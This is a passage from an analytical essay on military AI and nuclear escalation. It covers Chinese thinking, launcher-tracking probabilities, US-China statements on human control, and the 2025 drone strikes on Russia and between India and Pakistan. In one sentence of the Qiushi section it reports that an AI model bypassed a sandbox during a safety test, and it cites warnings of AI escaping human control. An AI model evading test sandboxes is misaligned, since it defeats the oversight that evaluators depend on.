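Zhang is a lecturer in his university's school of Marxism. His later article, *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (Zhang 2024), funded by the Ministry of Education, presents China's three "global initiatives", on development, security and civilisation, as the answer to the problems of governing AI. He is therefore broadly close to official thinking, but there is no sign that he knows how China's missile forces run their warning centres. The same caution applies to Chen and Zhu. Publication shows that the authorities tolerate an argument, but not that they accept it or that military leaders have read it.

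Some of the other authors work at institutions closer to the armed forces, such as the Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defence Technology. Saalman notes that their papers deal largely with American systems and draw on Western reports. A Chinese warning that AI weakens deterrence may therefore have come from an American source. Even so, the argument is known in China, where it could equally encourage engineers to counter the American systems or to copy them.

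Government documents are better evidence of the state's view, but they are much vaguer. In a December 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China said "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and people must be able to suspend them at any time. In September 2026 its deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, urged caution with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Sun named two of the dangers Chen and Zhu had described eight years earlier. On the public evidence, the Chinese state has acknowledged the risks, but the detailed explanations come from academics who may not speak for it.

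### Finding mobile missiles

China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia. Because it promises never to use them first, it depends entirely on those that would survive an attack. Many of its missiles are on heavy lorries, which are hard to hit because they move.

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. If analysts need ten minutes to find it in the picture, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Software that finds it in one minute reduces the distance to 1 kilometre and the area to about 3 square kilometres. But a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, enough time for the launcher to drive 30 kilometres. The attacker therefore needs continuous tracking, or weapons that are already nearby.

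Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, discussed such weapons in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He said that if the United States had slightly outdated information on a launcher in a forest, it might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying the launcher. A conventional weapon already circling in the area could destroy it faster. He imagined a president approving a single option to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons would attack the targets without separate approval for each strike. Vaddi said this might be 30 years away and that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now. His scenario is nevertheless very close to what Chen and Zhu feared in 2018.

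The effect on a small arsenal is easy to calculate. Let *n* be the number of launchers and *p* the probability that the attacker finds and destroys any one of them. If the outcomes are independent:

average number of survivors = *n* × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p*ⁿ

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
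| 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.004% |

If a state has 100 launchers, raising an attacker's chance of destroying each one from 0.95 to 0.99 makes a completely successful attack about sixty times more likely. The same improvement would make little difference to a state with 1,000 launchers.

An attacker would still have a 63% chance of leaving at least one launcher intact, and one missile could destroy a city. No sane government would accept that risk in peacetime. The threatened government may still worry, because any surviving missiles must also get past missile defences. An attacker might hope to shoot down two missiles, and the chance that two or fewer launchers survive is 12% at the lower figure and 92% at the higher one. A leader who already believed war was unavoidable might take the risk, and the other side's leaders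 would have to consider that.

Submarines are harder to find, because water blocks radar and most light, and listening for their faint noise takes a lot of work. Software could help by separating that noise from the sounds of ships and sea life across many sensors at once. A small fleet is especially vulnerable to this kind of tracking. If a state has two missile submarines at sea and a rival has a 50% chance of following each, the rival has a 25% chance of following both. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of following both rises to 81%. These figures are illustrative, since real detection rates are secret.

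### When one failure affects every launcher

The calculation for launchers assumes that each outcome is independent, which is unlikely. The attacker would probably hunt all the launchers with the same satellites and software, and the defender may hide them in the same kind of tunnel.

Suppose the attacker's tracking has a 90% chance of working as intended, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. There is a 10% chance that the defender has found a way to fool the tracking, which lowers that probability to 0.59. The average probability is still 0.95 and the average number of survivors is still 5, but the chance that no launchers survive rises from 0.6% to about 33%. If the deception works, about 41 launchers survive on average.

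Weaknesses that the launchers share therefore make the result more extreme for both sides. One mistake, such as a radio that gives away every launcher's position, could lose the defender its whole force. The attacker could start a war expecting a few launchers to survive and face dozens. Neither side can be sure of the result beforehand, because the attacker can practise tracking launchers in peacetime but cannot find out how they would behave in a war.

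Decoys are one of the cheaper defences. If the defender adds 400 convincing dummies to its 100 launchers, an attacker with only enough weapons for 200 targets will aim at about 40 real launchers. If its weapons destroy 95% of their targets, about 38 launchers will be destroyed and 62 will survive. AI might recognise the dummies, for example because they never refuel or have no guards nearby. The defender would then have to imitate an entire missile unit, which costs much more than an inflatable lorry.

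Hiding a launcher makes it harder for an attacker to find. The probability of destroying a launcher is the probability of finding it multiplied by the probability of destroying it once found. If the probability of destroying it once found is 0.95, even perfect tracking cannot raise the total above 0.95. To reach 0.99, an attacker would need both probabilities to be about 0.995. A tunnel, a forest or a cloudy week could easily keep the probability of finding it below that level, although radar satellites can image the ground through cloud.

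Hardening, Chen and Zhu's example, protects silos, whose positions a rival already knows. If stronger concrete lowers the chance of destroying each of 100 silos from 0.95 to 0.80, about 20 survive, and the chance of losing all of them is practically zero. For all these reasons, better tracking is more likely to make a government fear losing its arsenal than to let a rival destroy that arsenal. The fear alone could lead the government to launch in response to a doubtful warning.

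### The Biden–Xi statement

The statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 began with a proposal in Washington. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who took part in the same ChinaTalk interview as Vaddi, recalled suggesting a promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions in mid-2021. Defense Department officials found the idea strange. He said it entered the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost unnoticed because they had more important things to argue about. The officials who wrote the pledge also meant to seek a similar one from China, and getting one took about two years.

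The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, reportedly because the United States wanted to discuss managing competition, while China wanted looser limits on technology exports and joint research. China then reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024). Biden and Xi agreed on the wording in Lima, Peru, on 16 November. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that this was China's first such statement.

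In the White House text, quoted by Dawn, the leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear decisions. Neither sentence defines human control or provides a way to check it. Vaddi was pleased to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting, but said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement."

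The United States deliberately left early warning and intelligence analysis out of the statement. McGuire said that people who summarise the aim as "no AI in NC3" are badly wrong, because AI should be used throughout nuclear command and only the decision to use the weapons must remain with the president. Chinese officials have not explained publicly why they accepted the narrow wording. They may also have wanted to keep the option of using AI elsewhere in nuclear command, or they may have wanted to end Biden's last meeting with Xi on a good note.

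Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with reducing concern that major powers might automate launch decisions, and with showing that they could agree on something in this field. But China returned to the broader and vaguer phrase "relevant weapons systems" in its November 2025 white paper, and abstained on resolution 80/23 the next month.

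### Later talks with Trump

Before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House proposed that the US and Chinese governments each explain how they interpret the risks of particular systems, especially those that use AI, so that the other could correct any mistakes. This would help each side learn what the other understands without requiring either to reveal how its own systems work.

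Nothing public suggests that they did this. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue on AI after the visit, and emphasises a shared worry about misuse by terrorists and criminals. Washington had made no matching announcement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump said he had received "a very positive response" when he raised denuclearization, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his own statement.

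Trump and Xi agreed to more when they met in Washington that September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces.

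These arrangements could help if, for example, an American drone's software mistook a Chinese missile-warning radar for an air-defence radar and attacked it, because an officer in Washington could call at once to explain. But the published summaries do not define what counts as an incident, and the channel may be meant mainly for cyberattacks or for AI models that escape their developers' control. An officer in Beijing would also have to believe the caller, which is difficult if the two sides have not already discussed how such software fails. Trump made that discussion less likely when he told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up".

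In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and, according to the American account, agreed that people should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This may be broader than the 2024 statement, since major military decisions need not be nuclear ones, but neither government has explained how it will work. An agreement limited to major decisions would also leave out many others, perhaps including a strike by a single drone on a single radar. It is unclear whether the dialogue due that month covered nuclear warning or targeting.

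### Weapons and arsenal growth

Chinese diplomats urge caution, but the country's engineers are bringing AI into systems connected with nuclear forces. Saalman found reports that the Air Force Early Warning Academy has developed software to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles. The state-owned missile maker CASIC began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars. The army has awarded a contract to 4Paradigm, which advertises an automated machine-learning platform for decision-making and modelling. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, has published research on generative AI.

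Many other entries in the survey describe only possible uses. AI could help the DF-26 missile recognise and hit moving ships, and may assist the crews of nuclear-capable bombers. Saalman found no discussion of AI in connection with the JL-2 and JL-3 missiles that Chinese submarines carry. As with the American programs, a list of systems where AI would be useful is weak evidence that anyone has installed it in them.

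The DF-26 missile shows why caution about launch decisions may not be enough. Like Russia's Iskander, it can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. If AI makes it better at hitting ships, the United States has more reason to destroy its launchers early in a war, and might destroy nuclear weapons by doing so. This could happen even if every Chinese leader involved kept the promise made in Lima.

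China is also enlarging its arsenal. SIPRI estimated that it had at least 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 100 more than a year before. A government that took the tracking danger seriously could reasonably build more missiles. In the table above, when an attacker can destroy each launcher with probability 0.99, tripling the force from 100 to 300 lowers the chance of losing all of it from 37% to 5%. But China might also be building missiles to get past American missile defences, to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan, or for prestige, so the growth doesn't show that Chinese planners accept Chen and Zhu's argument.

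China's missile expansion also does not show that its official caution about AI is insincere. A government can believe that AI makes war more dangerous and still want more weapons in case war comes. American planners can see the new missiles but have no inside knowledge of why China built them. If they respond by getting better at tracking the missiles, they will confirm the fear that may have led China to expand.

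The November 2025 white paper also said that China is building capabilities in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Better warning could let leaders dismiss false alarms with more confidence. But if China also adopted a policy of launch on warning, a mistake by warning software would be much more dangerous. The paper does not announce such a policy.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide that went further than the usual official language. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, it could develop goals that differ from what people intended and might even threaten human survival.

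Part of this was already official policy. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and in July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". The essay adds the word "already" but cites no incident, though there had been some. In August, for instance, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

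Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published online eleven days later, repeats the warning word for word, so it was probably not a slip by one author. But other senior officials have different priorities. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September about deepfakes, influence operations and cyberattacks and, as Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, did not mention extinction. The foreign ministry took a middle position that month, calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

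An earlier sentence in Qing Yuan's essay is more relevant to war than the one about extinction. Qing Yuan writes that armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons faster, that AI command systems are shortening decision times, and that an algorithm's misjudgment can very easily escalate a conflict. The essay adds that international law does not settle who is responsible for war crimes in such cases. These are the academic writers' concerns about speed, error and accountability, now published in the Party's own journal, although the essay presents them as dangers for the world in general and does not discuss any Chinese system.

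The paper never mentions nuclear weapons. It attributes the lack of progress on controlling military AI to distrust between the major powers, which it blames on American-style export controls and exclusive alliances. It therefore recommends that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic, but it would postpone discussion of missile warning and launcher tracking until relations between China and the United States had improved, and a crisis might happen before then.

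## Drone attacks on nuclear-armed states in 2025

In May and June 2025, drones attacked military bases in three nuclear-armed states: India, Pakistan and Russia. Nobody used a nuclear weapon. The attacks are the best evidence so far on whether drones can cause a nuclear-armed state to escalate without intending to. But people were steering many of the drones, so the attacks are better evidence about uncrewed weapons in general than about autonomous ones.

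The argument that they could have this effect runs in four steps:

1. Drones are cheap and put no crew at risk, so a government uses them against targets it would not send pilots to attack. Some of those targets also serve the enemy's nuclear forces.
2. The enemy cannot tell how far the attack will go. Damage to a bomber or a radar may be all the attacker wants, or the start of an attempt to disarm the country.
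3. The enemy has little time to find out, because more weapons may already be on their way.
4. It is unsure who is responsible. An ally may have supplied the target data, or software may have picked a target that nobody ordered it to attack.

The enemy may then reply more harshly than the attacker expected, and the attacker may see that reply as unprovoked.

### Ukraine's strike on the bomber bases

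On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. Its head, Vasyl Maliuk, said in the SBU's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis* that it had smuggled 150 drones into Russia. The hired Russian drivers did not know what they were carrying. The SBU hit four bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. A fifth attack, on Ukrainka in Russia's far east, failed because the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

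Estimates of the damage vary widely. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. A senior NATO official said 40 were damaged, of which at least 10 to 13 were destroyed, according to Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025). Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reported that American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Early satellite pictures and videos of three of the bases showed eight Tu-95 and three Tu-22M3 bombers, two radar aircraft and a transport plane damaged or destroyed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*.

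By that count, the attack damaged or destroyed 8 of Russia's roughly 65 strategic nuclear bombers, or about 12%. The Tu-22M3 can carry nuclear weapons but is not part of the strategic force. Air-launched weapons make up 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, or about 21%. If each bomber carries an equal share of these weapons, Ukraine disrupted the delivery of about 2.5% of Russia's strategic warheads.

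Early confusion about the damage could itself have been dangerous. Gough (2025) points out in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds* that Western media repeated Ukraine's first figures before independent checks cut them by more than half. After a future attack, leaders could face pressure to escalate if they or the public believe an inflated damage report. That pressure was weaker in June because Russian officials played down the losses.

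### How autonomous the drones were

Pilots in Kyiv controlled the drones remotely through Russia's mobile phone network. Maliuk said that each pilot had a particular aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain to study, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Because mobile links are slow and unreliable, each drone had open-source autopilot software that kept it stable while it waited for commands.

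The drones had some autonomy as a backup. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* describes a mix of AI algorithms and manual control. Some drones that lost their signal switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and the warhead armed automatically when a drone reached its target. This suggests that a few drones may have finished their attacks without a pilot, though the agency did not say how many. These drones would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions, because they followed a planned route and people had already assigned the target aircraft.

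Experts disagree about whether the drones acted autonomously in the final seconds of flight. The *Drone Swarms* article, written within days of the attack, states that the drones "independently located and struck targets" after training to recognise Russian aircraft. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that Ukrainian planners studied old Soviet bombers in a museum to find their weak points, and that the pictures probably helped to train image-recognition software, but that there is no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. CEPA, another Washington think tank, also found no direct evidence of autonomous strikes. The CSIS and CEPA accounts are more convincing because they fit what Maliuk said about his pilots.

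### What Russia's doctrine allows

In November 2024, Russia had lowered its doctrine's threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The 2020 version allowed such a response if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The table compares the attack of 1 June with the relevant clauses of the new doctrine's official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

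| Clause | Condition for possible nuclear use | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 19(c) | An attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces" | Disputed |
| 19(d) | Conventional aggression that creates "a critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity | Very doubtful |
| 19(e) | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border | Apparently not, since the drones took off inside Russia |

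The *Drone Swarms* article concludes that the attack met clause 19(c). Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagreed in an interview for Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025). He said the attack did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, which depends on land-based and submarine missiles, and that bombers play "at best a supporting role". Podvig's argument is stronger, because the attack affected so few warheads. An attack on a missile-warning radar would fit the clause much more closely, and Ukraine had sent drones against such radars in May 2024.

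Another clause treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the "participation or support" of a nuclear one as a joint attack. Uncertainty about responsibility could have mattered most under this clause. Russia's Foreign Ministry alleged that the West had supported the operation, and a deputy foreign minister urged Washington and London to prevent further escalation. Trump told Putin that Ukraine had not informed the United States beforehand, according to the Kremlin aide quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump warns Putin will seek revenge for Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025). Podvig thought Ukraine had not needed American intelligence, because someone with binoculars on a hill could have confirmed that the bombers were there.

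These clauses list conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons, but the president decides whether to do so. One of the doctrine's principles is to keep the scale, time and place of nuclear use uncertain, so a foreign government cannot work out from the text where the threshold lies.

### Why Russia held back

Russia's Defence Ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases and reported no casualties. Putin told Trump on 4 June that he would have to respond. Two days later, Russian missiles and about 400 drones struck Ukrainian cities, killing four people and injuring 80, according to The Kyiv Independent. But Russia had launched 472 drones the night before the strike on its bombers, so its retaliation looked much like its existing campaign. Russia gave no public sign of changing its nuclear posture.

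*Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) attributes this to Russia's years of using the bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine, which made them in practice conventional weapons and a legitimate target. Ukraine's choice of targets may also have helped. Podvig noted that Ukraine seemed to have attacked only the types of aircraft that were bombing it and to have spared the Tu-160. The SBU, however, lists a Tu-160 among the aircraft it hit.

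The *Drone Swarms* article puts more weight on who was behind an attack. The Kremlin reacted mildly when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023. After the strikes on warning radars in May 2024, which Moscow linked to Western support, a deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical" response. When Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia that November, Moscow launched a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. Russia reacted more strongly in the two cases where it saw a Western role, but the reason is unclear because radars also matter more to nuclear retaliation than bombers do. Russia also alleged Western help in June 2025, yet reacted mildly.

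Gough adds that Russia's army was probably near its full capacity and had few conventional options left. Moscow also had a diplomatic reason for restraint, since it wanted the United States to stay out of the war.

The Kremlin has not said which of these reasons counted. If Russia held back because bombers are dispensable, it would react much more strongly to an attack on a missile submarine in port, but if it held back because Ukraine acted alone, it might tolerate that too. Gough's main worry is that Kyiv could conclude from June 2025 that Russia will tolerate attacks by Ukraine alone, when in fact Russia held back because it could spare the bombers. Escalation from that mistake would be inadvertent in the strict sense, and autonomy would not have caused it. In February 2025, about 15 experts at a workshop held by his organisation, Open Nuclear Network, had estimated a 23% chance that Ukraine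 would deliberately damage a Russian nuclear-capable missile or launch platform by the end of 2026, and Ukraine did so within four months.

Russia has since behaved as though it expects more attacks. In May 2026, satellite pictures showed anti-drone nets over at least two missile submarines in Kamchatka, about 7,400 km from Ukraine, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti. That month Russia also held a three-day nuclear exercise with more than 64,000 troops, which the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) described as a response to Ukraine's deep drone strikes. The drones did lead to some nuclear signalling, but only a year later and after many more attacks.

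Russia knew before the strike that drones threatened its bombers, but it had failed to protect them. Ukrainian drones had damaged bombers at the Engels base in 2022, and officers began to talk about building shelters. The defence minister promised them in July 2024. A few days before the attack, he inspected a model of a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone. Starchak blames bureaucracy, the loss of flexibility that hangars cause, and an old assumption that fear of a nuclear reply would stop anyone from attacking part of the nuclear force. The air force had moved some bombers to distant bases for safety, but Ukraine attacked them there. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* considers the failure of Russia's nuclear deterrent the most significant thing about the operation.

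### India and Pakistan, 7–10 May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so their fighting is a harder test than a conflict in which only one side has them. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Four days of fighting began on 7 May. Much of the record consists of claims by one side that the other disputes.

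| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Hit nine sites that it called terrorist camps, and said it had avoided military ones | Claimed to have shot down five Indian jets; India later admitted losing some |
| 8 May | Attacked air-defence radars, including one at Lahore | Claimed to have brought down 25 Harop drones; denied Indian reports that it had attacked 15 places overnight |
| 9 May | Reported 300 to 400 Pakistani drones at 36 places overnight; sent armed drones against four air-defence sites | Maintained that its own retaliation had not yet begun |
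| 10 May | Fired missiles at air bases, including Nur Khan near the capital | Attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones |

India's Israeli-made Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. An operator can watch through its camera and call off the attack. It can also home in on radar signals by itself, and in that mode it would be an autonomous weapon by most definitions. India has not disclosed which mode it used against the radars. India identified many of the Pakistani drones as the Songar, a Turkish model that an operator flies remotely. The Harop is therefore the only weapon in either episode that may have selected more than a few targets by itself, and there is no public proof that it did.

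After the air battle of 7 May, India kept its jets back for about two days, and drones did much of the fighting. This part of the table gives some support to the idea that drones are a gentler way to fight. But the drones also attacked air defences, which probably made the missile strikes of 10 May easier. In three days India went from hitting what it called terrorist camps to firing missiles at major air bases, and Pakistan was attacking Indian bases too.

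India also used AI to find targets. An Indian officer acknowledged a targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94%, according to *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, an essay by Nazir and Imtiaz, two scholars with ties to universities in Islamabad. They take this to mean that one strike in 17 could be wrong. If so, and if the errors were independent, 17 strikes would have a 65% chance of including at least one mistake, and 50 strikes a 95% chance. But the figure probably describes how often the software identified things correctly, and officers may have caught some errors before anyone fired. The figure is of little use unless we know what the system was looking for and how anyone checked its accuracy. As far as is publicly known, the software supported decisions made by people.

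The most dangerous moment seems to have involved an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flying towards Nur Khan, a base close to the headquarters of the division that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said in July 2025 that the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had an interest in making India look reckless, but the missile flies at almost three times the speed of sound, so the time was certainly short. Small drones are much slower, which suggests that the fear of having too little time to decide applies more to fast missiles than to the drones used in 2025.

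### False reports and the ceasefire

Fabricated evidence spread throughout the fighting. Nazir and Imtiaz describe AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. A doctored video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. After the ceasefire, a rumour spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied the strike, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation.

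Nazir and Imtiaz think the disinformation could easily have lengthened the war and even led to a nuclear confrontation, but there is no public evidence that either government acted on a fake. On 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that one was taking place. These conflicting official statements would have given an analyst in Delhi who heard the forged audio that day some reason to believe it.

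The fighting stopped on the afternoon of 10 May, when Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart and they agreed on a ceasefire from 5 p.m. Indian time. Trump announced it first and took credit. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. Both accounts may be partly right, since American officials had been calling the two governments. The officers' telephone line worked that day, although Nazir and Imtiaz write that the two countries have no hotline "worthy of the name".

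### The missile of March 2022

The same line had been little help three years earlier. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile, which came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. Pakistan said it had tracked the missile and that it had travelled 124 km over its territory in less than four minutes. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day. India did not acknowledge it until 11 March, when it expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance.

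Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation. India held its own investigation and found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, which meant the first explanation had been at best incomplete. India dismissed the officers in August. Pakistan rejected the result as inadequate.

Both sides showed restraint. According to a Bloomberg report that month, Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in reply but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Relations were calm and only one missile had come, which helped. If the accident had happened on the morning of 10 May 2025, Pakistan would have been unlikely to see it as a mistake.

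If an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target, its owner would have to find out what had happened, admit it and be believed, perhaps within minutes. India faced the same problem in 2022, although no software chose the missile's course by itself. India took two days to admit the launch, and it only had to question its own launch crew to find out what had happened. With a learning system, engineers might need weeks to find the cause, and any attacker could falsely blame the software for a deliberate strike.

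### What the two governments concluded

Three weeks after the ceasefire, India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said there was a lot of space between conventional operations and the nuclear threshold. His Pakistani counterpart, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, agreed that neither side had moved towards nuclear weapons. But he warned that a miscalculation was always possible, and that a future war might spread too fast for outsiders to mediate.

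Pakistan has connected this danger with autonomous weapons more directly than India has. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that one nuclear-armed state had, for the first time, used autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles against another. He said that AI makes it easier to resort to force and leaves less time for diplomacy. He explained part of the escalation argument fairly, but he was also accusing India, and Pakistan has not shown that the munitions operated autonomously. Zamir Akram, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear planners, has made a similar point about the entanglement of conventional and strategic weapons.

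Indian officials say much less. Saalman found that they mostly present military AI as a way to guard borders, fight terrorism and wage conventional war. In 2018, a Ministry of Defence task force mentioned nuclear warfare among the areas for AI but gave no details, and a long official report from 2022 on AI in defence does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys declined to discuss the subject with her. Retired officers and academics have said more, recommending human oversight, openness and confidence-building measures.

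Six days after the ceasefire, India submitted a paper to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. India called human judgment and oversight "essential", but wanted any rules to exclude all uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. Such rules would not cover a Harop with an operator watching, even if the operator did nothing. Saalman calls this a narrow formulation and thinks it makes India's nuclear restraint on AI hard to compare with that of other states.

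India's nuclear arrangements allow for some caution. A 2003 government statement gives a political council under the prime minister sole authority to order nuclear use. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except possibly in response to a major biological or chemical attack, and it plans for massive retaliation. Pakistan has made no promise against first use, so an Indian drone that damaged Pakistan's nuclear forces could have graver consequences than a Pakistani drone that damaged India's.

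India is also using AI in and around its nuclear forces. The laboratory that develops the Agni missiles uses AI to streamline production. India's Rafale jets, which can carry nuclear bombs, have French equipment that processes reconnaissance pictures up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The navy is thought to be adding AI to the system that manages engines and damage control on new warships, including nuclear vessels. None of these uses involves launching a weapon. India has not assigned a nuclear mission to its planned Ghatak combat drone, but Saalman thinks such drones could still contribute to escalation, as could an underwater drone that collided with a rival's submarine.

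Nazir and Imtiaz conclude from the same survey that India has adopted AI faster than its public position suggests. They may be right, but they attribute to China some programmes that Saalman lists under India, so their details need checking.

### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

The main evidence against the escalation argument comes from war games. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave teams of national-security professionals, including military officers, similar crises and varied whether the aircraft involved had a crew. The teams tended to choose more forceful retaliation when an opponent shot down a crewed aircraft than when they lost a drone. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint". With no dead or captured pilot, leaders have less to avenge and can more easily decide not to retaliate.

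Because the scenarios were otherwise alike, the difference probably came from the crew. But the players knew it was a game and faced no pressure from voters or grieving families. At least one real case also suggests that a crew makes a difference. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

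India and Pakistan also lost many drones in May 2025, and neither gave those losses as a reason to escalate. Lin-Greenberg's finding that states show restraint after losing a drone is much less relevant to Russia, which lost bombers on the ground and no drones. A government does not have the same reason for restraint when a drone hits its bombers, radar or soldiers. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

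Restraint over each lost drone can also lead governments to fly more drones and lose more of them. Suppose an opponent shoots down one flight in ten. If a government sends 10 crewed flights and each loss has a 20% chance of leading to retaliation, it should expect 0.2 retaliations. If it sends 100 drones and the chance falls to 4%, it should expect 0.4. These numbers are invented, but drone traffic has increased. If India's count is right, several hundred Pakistani drones appeared over its territory in a single night.

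## Simulated crises with human and machine players

Nobody has fought a nuclear war using AI, so researchers get most of their data on AI in nuclear crises from simulations. People or language models play imaginary governments, and the researchers count how often the players threaten or attack each other.

To build such a simulation, designers first assign each player a country with goals and forces. They then write a menu of possible actions, often as an escalation ladder. The American strategist Herman Kahn made such ladders famous in the 1960s with one of 44 rungs that led up to all-out nuclear war. In many simulations the players move at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. After each turn, fixed rules or an umpire decide who gained. These design choices affect the result, because players cannot compromise unless the menu includes that option, and they have a reason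 to escalate when the rules reward whoever climbs higher.

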